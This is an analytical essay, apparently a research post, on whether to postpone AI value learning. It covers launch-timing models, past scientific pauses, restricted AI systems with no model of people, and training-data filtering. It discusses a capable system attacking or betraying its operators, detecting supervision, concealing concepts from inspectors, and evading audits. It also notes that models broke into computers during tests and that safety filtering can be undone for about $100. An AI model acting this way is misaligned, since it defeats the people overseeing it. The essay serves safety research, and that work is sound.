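*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the answer is 9.4 years. With a 20% initial risk, it is only 8 months.

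Very fast and very slow progress both usually favour an early launch. If safety research removes 90% of the risk each year, the work is soon done. If it achieves nothing, waiting doesn't make the launch any safer, and people keep dying in the meantime. The exception is when the risk is 99% and never falls, in which case Bostrom's answer is never to launch. Long waits are favoured when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but real. Most supporters of postponement believe they are in roughly this situation.

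Carlsmith objects to the assumed death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by dividing 1 by the 40 years that the average person has left. But most of those deaths will come late in life, and only about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Using that rate in Bostrom's formula changes the answers a great deal. In the table, the first number in each cell uses a death rate of 2.5% and the second uses 0.75%.

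| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none / none | none / 26 years | 14 / 72 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 11 years | 9 / 20 years | 14 / 25 years |
| 50% | 2.6 / 4.4 years | 3.9 / 5.7 years | 4.6 / 6.4 years |

The lower death rate is more accurate for waits of a few years. It is too low for waits of several decades, because the people alive today will be much older by then, so the 72 years is certainly too long. The best answers for long waits probably lie between the two figures. Even so, what looked like a case for launching within months can become a case for waiting several years.

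Similar reasoning applies to a tool that does nothing until it passes its test. Suppose the tool has a 5% chance of arriving each year and would remove all the risk from AI. With a death rate of 2.5% a year, a person who waits has about a 5/(5 + 2.5) = 67% chance of living to see it, so waiting is better than launching now if the risk from AI is above 33%. With a death rate of 0.75%, the threshold is 13%. If twenty years pass without a result and the estimated chance of arrival falls to 2.5% a year, the thresholds rise to 50% and 23%. People who had good reason to wait may therefore later decide to stop waiting on the same reasoning, even though AI has not become any safer.

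Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when AGI exists but nobody has released it widely. Researchers could then study the real system in confinement and get its help, which he calls a "safety windfall". He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

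These are exactly the times when the assumed rates change. Under the model, people should wait while progress is fast and stop waiting when it slows. That is sensible, but the model contains no evidence about when progress will slow. If the windfall lasted five years, the best pause would probably be longer. Researchers who study a confined AGI also have to keep it confined, and by Gan's reasoning, the months they spend with their most dangerous system are the hardest to obtain.

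People who care about later generations should usually wait longer. Bostrom leaves future people out of this analysis. Carlsmith counts them and compares AI risk with the chance that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, would destroy humanity's future, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove this danger, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of waiting reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks reductions of that size would be easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

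Carlsmith also warns against requiring a formal proof or overwhelming agreement that AI is safe before ending a pause, since each further year of waiting has its own risks. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed acceptance test. Developers could answer it by agreeing in advance to lower the pass mark a little as the wait goes on, but a company that disliked the test would then have a reason to stall.

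### What arrived in three scientific pauses

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria with new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. They called for an international meeting and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study the hazards and write guidelines.

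They got most of this quickly. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. One precaution was a new tool, a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama built one, and NIH approved it in 1976, the same year it published its guidelines. NIH scientists later put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979.

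The pause in gain-of-function research went differently. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It wanted a policy for deciding which experiments to fund, and NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for a roughly 1,000-page assessment of the risks and benefits. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review process.

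The government got the policy it was waiting for, but nobody had produced a much safer way to do the experiments, and scientists still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were. The pause had not required a safer method or agreement about the danger. In May 2025 a new executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written another policy.

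Heritable genome editing has been postponed the longest. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. He Jiankui went ahead anyway three years later. The organisers of another summit said in 2023 that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

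Better editing tools did arrive during those years. Base editing, which appeared in 2016, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, and prime editing followed in 2019. Scientists developed both mainly for basic research and for treating patients, and would have wanted them even if nobody planned to edit embryos. But in 2020 scientists reported that cutting an embryo's DNA with the older method could make the embryo lose large parts of a chromosome. Nobody had an equivalent research programme for producing broad agreement in society, and that agreement hasn't come.

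During the recombinant DNA pause, paid researchers worked on a clearly described tool, and it was ready within about two years. The gain-of-function pause produced the assessment that had been paid for. Heritable editing tools improved because other people were paying for them, but nobody was paid to produce the agreement, and it was not reached. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that people should ask who will work on each tool during the wait, and why.

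The recombinant DNA case was also unusually easy. Biologists stopped only a few kinds of experiment, so the rest of the field kept advancing and biologists had good reasons to want the pause to end. The bacteria turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so further research made it easier to resume the stopped experiments. If advanced AI is as dangerous as supporters of postponement believe, researchers may instead keep finding reasons to wait.

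For value learning, interpretability and formal verification resemble base editing. AI and software companies want them for their own products, so progress would probably continue even if nobody planned to postpone value learning, though a complete halt to AI development might remove some of the funding. Brain emulation has far fewer supporters and would need someone to fund its expensive experiments. Theory is closest to heritable editing. Researchers can work on the mathematics, but people must also agree on what counts as a mistake in someone's choices, and no laboratory is responsible for producing that agreement.

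## Dividing the tool-building with a system that has no model of people

If developers postpone value learning, someone has to build the tools in the meantime. One candidate is the advanced AI system already in the plan, which has no model of people. It could work around the clock, and its developers would have less reason to fear that it was manipulating them.

Hubinger doubts that a system with no model of people could do this work. Of the 11 proposals he compares, STEM AI, which confines a model to science, engineering and mathematics, is the only one he says "can't be used to do alignment work". Such a system is safe because it doesn't think about people, but aligning an AI system with people requires thinking about them.

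He also worries that the system's inventions could make advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to align. Suppose the system can instantly do 90% of the work of designing better AI chips but only 30% of the work of aligning AI. A ten-year chip project would then take one year, while a ten-year alignment project would still take seven. The system's owners could refuse to give it chip problems, but its discoveries about materials might help chip designers anyway.

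Arbital's page on behaviorist genies similarly concedes that a ban on modelling minds would block several obvious ways to make progress on identifying what people value. The ban covers AI minds, including the system's own, as well as human ones. Applied strictly, it would even block interpretability research, since working out what another network represents is a way of modelling an AI mind.

Hubinger suggests one exception, which is that developers could focus the system on technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, though he finds it quite unclear whether this would be possible or would help. He also points out that breakthroughs such as cures for major diseases could give the system's owners enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning other AI, though the system would not be doing the alignment research itself.

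### Work that a program can score

Hubinger treats alignment work as a single job, but building each tool takes several steps, and some have little to do with people. One possible way to find these steps comes from an audience member at the discussion between Garrabrant and Shah, who remarked that the methods behind game-playing AI suit problems a computer could solve by trying every possibility, given unlimited time. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can score millions of practice games without human judgment. A system could learn other kinds of work in the same way if a program can score the results.

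| Tool | What a program can score | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Whether a short list of features rebuilds a network's activations, and whether changing a feature has the predicted effect | What the feature means to people, and whether the network uses it to help or to manipulate them |
| Formal verification | Whether a proof follows from its assumptions | Whether the specification covers everything that counts as harm |
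| Theory | Whether a theorem about precisely defined agents is true | Which definition of values to use, and which choices are mistakes |
| Brain emulation | Whether a model of a neuron predicts recordings from a real one | Whether the whole emulation is sane |

Formal verification is the easiest work to divide cleanly between people and a system that has no model of them. A system asked to prove that a drug pump never lets *D* exceed a limit *L* doesn't need to be told that *D* is a dose or that a patient will receive it, though doctors would still have to choose *L*.

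The theoretical work divides less evenly. Given a list of possible planners (rules that turn a person's values into choices), the system could prove which experiments would reveal the values behind the choices. But someone else has to decide which planners belong on the list and which of them count as making mistakes. Theorists have made the least progress on those decisions, so even a perfect mathematical assistant might not shorten the wait much.

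In interpretability work, a restricted system that learned to predict the activations of a value learner's network could pick up the detailed model of people that the network contains. It would be safer to have the system develop methods on networks that contain no information about people, and have human researchers apply those methods to the value learner.

People would do the work in the right-hand column, perhaps with help from ordinary language models. Those assistants would model people, so some of the original worry about manipulation would return. People could at least limit the assistants to suggesting meanings and objections, while the restricted system did the calculations. But the human work would still limit how fast the project could go. If half the work on a tool requires human judgement, a system that does the other half instantly makes the project at most twice as fast.

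### Scanning a brain and judging the emulation

A restricted system could work on the physics and chemistry of brain emulation, Hubinger's exception. It could design microscopes, invent dyes, and learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. In another remark from the discussion, an audience member described emulation without mentioning people, as the problem of extracting the maximum information from a lump of organic matter. But somebody would still have to say which information mattered, since most of what can be measured in a brain is the random jostling of molecules.

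In Arbital's *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) explains why this last requirement is hard. A brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and even an excellent emulation will soon do things the original would not have done. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable. Yudkowsky's example of an unacceptable one is a slight, systematic error in modeling serotonin, a chemical involved in mood, that turns the emulated person into a psychopath. A brain could also be said to compute whether its synapses have fired an odd or even number of times in total. An emulation that gets this wrong has lost nothing anyone cares about, but a system with no model of people has no basis for treating the two errors differently.

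Yudkowsky hopes the system could avoid the question by checking only small pieces. It would compare simulated neurons and synapses with real ones, up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns, which are small groups of cells in the brain's outer layer. If every piece behaves like the real thing, the whole brain might too. This would suit a restricted system, because two columns are far from being a person. It would also avoid the risk of creating and killing millions of people, which might happen if the system tested millions of whole brains by running each for ten seconds.

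The weakness is that small errors can all be in the same direction. Suppose each of a million simulated neurons releases about 1% too much or too little serotonin. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel out, and the average is wrong by only about 0.001%. If every neuron releases 1% too much, the average is 1% too high, even though no single neuron is less accurate than before. Testers could catch this error by averaging over many neurons, but they could take countless different averages, and they would need to know which ones affect a person's character. A comment on the page says that tests on columns might miss small differences that together produce an 80% chance of schizophrenia.

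Another comment proposes a test that needs no definition of sanity. One AI system builds the simulation, and an equally capable one tries to tell it apart from the real brain. If the second system can't, the simulation passes. The test could fail in two ways. The second system might always find some harmless difference, so no simulation fast enough to be useful would ever pass. Or it might miss a harmful difference, just as a clever reader can miss a well-hidden message in an ordinary letter.

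People would have to talk to the emulation and decide whether it was sane, ideally people who had known the original. Developers would also need to keep the restricted system away from the finished emulation, because a system that assembled all the pieces of a human brain would hold a more detailed human model than any value learner. They could have the restricted system fit the individual pieces and leave the assembly to ordinary software that doesn't learn. Hubinger's exception therefore covers much of the laboratory work in brain emulation, which is a large and expensive part, but not the decision about whether the emulation is fit to do research.

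### Studying chess and protein networks

Researchers could also study the restricted system instead of putting it to work. If they can't understand a network trained only on chess, they are unlikely to understand one that models people.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network represented many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a system will be too alien to understand if it doesn't learn from people, at least for tasks whose rules push every good player towards similar ideas.

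Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had rejected, and recorded the network's activations at each step. They then looked for a direction *v* in the activations on which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

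*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻.

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected lines. Suppose the chosen line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 0), while the rejected line gives (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) passes because the chosen line scores higher at both steps, 3 to 1 and then 4 to 1. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where the chosen line scores 0 and the rejected line scores 2. The method needs no human labels, and among the directions that pass, it favours those that use few of the network's activation values.

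Fewer than 2% of the directions found this way passed tests for both usefulness and novelty. To test usefulness, the researchers trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

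Schut and colleagues then taught some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

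Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. If the puzzles were independent, a difference that large would appear by luck only about one time in fifty. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. But no comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary puzzles, so the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept.

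Schut and colleagues also had great difficulty saying what the concepts were. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which lured a black pawn forward, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. They could describe this plan, but not exactly what it had in common with the other examples of the same concept, so they taught with examples instead of words.

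People can learn an idea from a chess network before anyone has a name for it, which is good news for interpretability. But chess has an independent measure of success, because good ideas win games. If a value learner taught people a new concept of welfare in the same way, and they then agreed with its judgements more often, the increase in agreement wouldn't show whether they had gained a real insight or been manipulated.

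Networks trained on proteins offer a different kind of practice. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing ones, much as other language models predict missing words. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features, to several of these models. According to the review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, correspond to structures such as exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps in its working copy, and introns, the parts it cuts out.

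The autoencoders found these features without any model of people, but in three projects the names came from people or from systems that had learned from people. The same review describes InterPLM, whose developers used a natural-language model to label features automatically. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) draws on a larger effort, in which GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of a protein model and assigned 2,984 of them to sites where other molecules bind. The method in *ProtSAE* (2025) uses a human-made database of biological concepts during the autoencoder's training, so that the features are closer to ideas biologists already have.

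It is less clear that practice on such networks helps with systems that model people. The mathematics is the same, and the background section of *PairSAE* (2026) gives a single formula for sparse autoencoders and cites uses of the method on language, proteins and genomes. So far, though, researchers have mostly transferred ideas in the other direction. *SAE-RNA* (2025) describes how they developed these methods on language models and then extended them to molecules.

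Laboratory experiments can show whether researchers have interpreted a protein network's features correctly, and language has no equivalent check. If a feature seems to mark a binding site, a laboratory can test whether anything binds there. Researchers could use such tests to measure how often a method gives wrong answers, and drop bad methods before relying on them for a value learner. But nothing would lead a protein network to conceal its concepts from the people who inspect it, so a method that finds concepts there may still fail on a system that does conceal them, and success on proteins is very little evidence that it wouldn't.

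### Reasoning about agents in general

Some of the most useful research, including decision theory and much of the theory of values, falls between physics and people because it is about agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. A listener asked Garrabrant and Shah where they would draw the line. Thinking about agents in general doesn't seem to count as modelling humans, and it might be most of what AI safety requires. But a system that understood agents might attack whoever was running it, even if it never learned that they were human.

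Garrabrant found general reasoning about agents scary, though less so than models of people. Shah thought that anyone who wanted to exclude all reasoning a system could use to plan a betrayal should probably exclude this too. Garrabrant also worried that excluding it might be impossible, since a system may be unable to do anything very powerful without thinking about agents, if only because it has to decide how to use its own thinking time. He didn't know which parts of agency were unavoidable, but said that if certain parts were, a lot of plans were doomed.

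AlphaZero reasons about its opponent without any model of people. It assumes the opponent will play about as well as it does. Schut and colleagues point out that human players may also exploit an opponent's tiredness, limited skill or shortage of time. Developers might therefore allow models of ideal agents and ban models of flawed ones. A system under this rule could still study auctions, or prove theorems about when an agent would let somebody switch it off.

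Value learning has to account for flawed agents, such as someone who pays for a gym and never goes. Researchers could hide the connection to people by calling her "agent 17" and describing her only as a formula that gives too much weight to the near future. A few such formulas would reveal little about people, but the more accurately a list of them described real human errors, the closer it would come to being a human model, whatever labels the researchers used. Theorems about simple, invented agents are therefore the safest to delegate, but they are less useful than theorems about people.

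A system that understood agents might also need very few clues to conclude that one was supervising it. If someone rejects its proofs and explains why, the explanations reveal a good deal about that person. A proof checker's results reveal much less, because the checker applies the same fixed rules every time. This is another reason to limit the system to work that a program can score. The choice of problems would still be a clue that someone had set them.

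### Keeping people out of the training data

The division of labour works only if the restricted system stays ignorant of people. A simpler version, which Arbital lists as an open problem, is to build an AI that never knows or wants to know what is in your basement, whatever else it learns. People are harder to exclude than a basement because they have affected almost everything the system might study.

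Human monitors probably couldn't approve each new topic by hand. The behaviorist genie page considers a system that tries to start a new model of people once a second. If each check took a minute, 60 monitors would have to be working at all times, and all of them would have to be careful.

Developers could instead remove information about people from the training data. The best evidence on how well this works comes from attempts to remove dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Their stricter filter dropped documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the main training set. On one type of test, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the forbidden topics, and the researchers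 saw no loss of ability elsewhere. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand.

Training a finished model to avoid a topic works less well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, cites research suggesting that such training often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact underneath. A language model trained to refuse to think about people would probably still have its model of them. According to *DETER* (2026), filtering also works less well if developers start it partway through training. Developers would therefore have to train a restricted system from scratch.

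*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filtering still works as models grow. The researchers trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest ordinary model to the largest, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. The filtered models therefore fell further behind on viral proteins as they grew, which is promising for anyone who wants to keep a large system ignorant of a particular subject.

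Most of the loss in predictive performance, however, was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the ordinary one. Likewise, a system could predict human behaviour poorly on average but still predict one kind well, such as what inspectors overlook. Developers would have to test it on each kind separately.

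Relearning was also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest model's performance on viral proteins with at most about $80 of computing, and they estimate that anyone with suitable data could undo O'Brien and colleagues' filtering for less than $100. This is a serious problem for models that anyone can download. It matters less for a restricted system that its developers keep private, but it supports Shah's warning that a capable system could learn about people quickly if it tried. The system would need data about people to do this, so its developers would have to control everything it could read.

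The problems developers give the system can also contain information about people. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose training data had been filtered to exclude a topic. When given a passage that answered a question on that topic, these models used it about as well as ordinary ones. A system asked to design a transit network would likewise find information about people in the passenger records, even if it had never seen any before.

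Filtering out people would also be a far larger job than filtering out biological threats, because most writing is by, for and about people. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of what it was meant to remove, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. If a training set contained 100 billion tokens about people, a filter with the same accuracy would leave 2 billion of them, enough to fill about 20,000 books. It would also remove about 125 billion tokens that weren't about people.

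Filters can be more precise than this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted material often appears in documents that are otherwise fine. This method could take the names and anecdotes out of a physics textbook. But the book would still spend ten pages on an idea that confuses students and two lines on one that doesn't, and a filter can't remove that pattern without removing the physics.

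A model may also infer facts that its developers left out of its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a language model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, though the distance data never named it. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found models much less able to combine separate facts from training into new knowledge. Today's models are probably better at this. However, the model in the first paper had already read about Paris and only had to recognise it, while a system that had never read about people would have to form the idea of a person from hints.

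Another approach allows for some forbidden material getting through. Developers train the model so that knowledge of a topic collects in a chosen set of its parameters, and then delete those parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that this can work even when developers have identified only half of the unwanted examples, because knowledge from the rest tends to collect in the same parameters. Maiwald and colleagues note that it can also produce two versions of a model, one with the knowledge and one without. Developers postponing value learning could therefore store the part that models people and put it back when the tools are ready. But these experiments concern narrow topics, and knowledge of people may be too mixed up with a language model's other knowledge to remove.

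### The best scientific systems of 2026

Several impressive scientific systems already have almost no model of people. ESM-2, the design that Maiwald and colleagues used, learns only from protein sequences, and Evo 2 learns only from genomes. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. These systems contain faint traces of people, because scientists chose which organisms to study, but a system couldn't learn to flatter an inspector from amino acid sequences. However, each does a narrow range of work, and none could take on a new branch of science by itself.

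Claude and OpenAI's models, the systems behind this autumn's mathematical proofs, learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and so did the agents that now verify software for about a dollar a theorem. Anyone who insisted on a prover without a model of people would have to give up the strongest provers available.

Developers could try to build another kind of system, starting with only the rules of logic and a proof checker. Garrabrant imagined a system that taught itself mathematics in roughly this way, learning which ideas were useful much as AlphaZero taught itself chess. Shah thought it would be far easier to learn reasoning from people, and would probably have bet against getting good scientific reasoning in general without them. Five years later, he looks right about which route is easier, but this is weaker evidence about whether the other route is possible, because companies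 have put far more money into language models. One obstacle is that a checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving, so people would have to write good problems for the system.

It is also unclear how much a restricted prover would add. People can already rely on a checked proof from a language model they don't trust. The language model could still do harm while working, for example by breaking into other computers, as several did during security tests this year. A system that knew only mathematics would be much less able to do that. But developers can reduce this danger in other ways, such as running the language model on a machine without internet access.

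A restricted system can't help with questions about what people value, whose answers no program can check. It can help most with problems in physics and chemistry whose solutions people must judge by inspection and a limited number of tests, such as the design of a brain scanner. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits applies fully here. A scanner that misreads one synapse in a thousand might pass every test and still ruin an emulation, but a designer that has no model of its inspectors can't aim for the faults they tend to miss.

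Researchers could measure this advantage before anyone builds a powerful restricted system. They could have a language model and a system trained only on physics each design the same simple instrument many times, then pay a separate team to look for faults that the inspectors missed in the designs they approved. If the inspectors missed no more faults in the language model's designs than in the other system's, there would be much less reason to use the less capable system.
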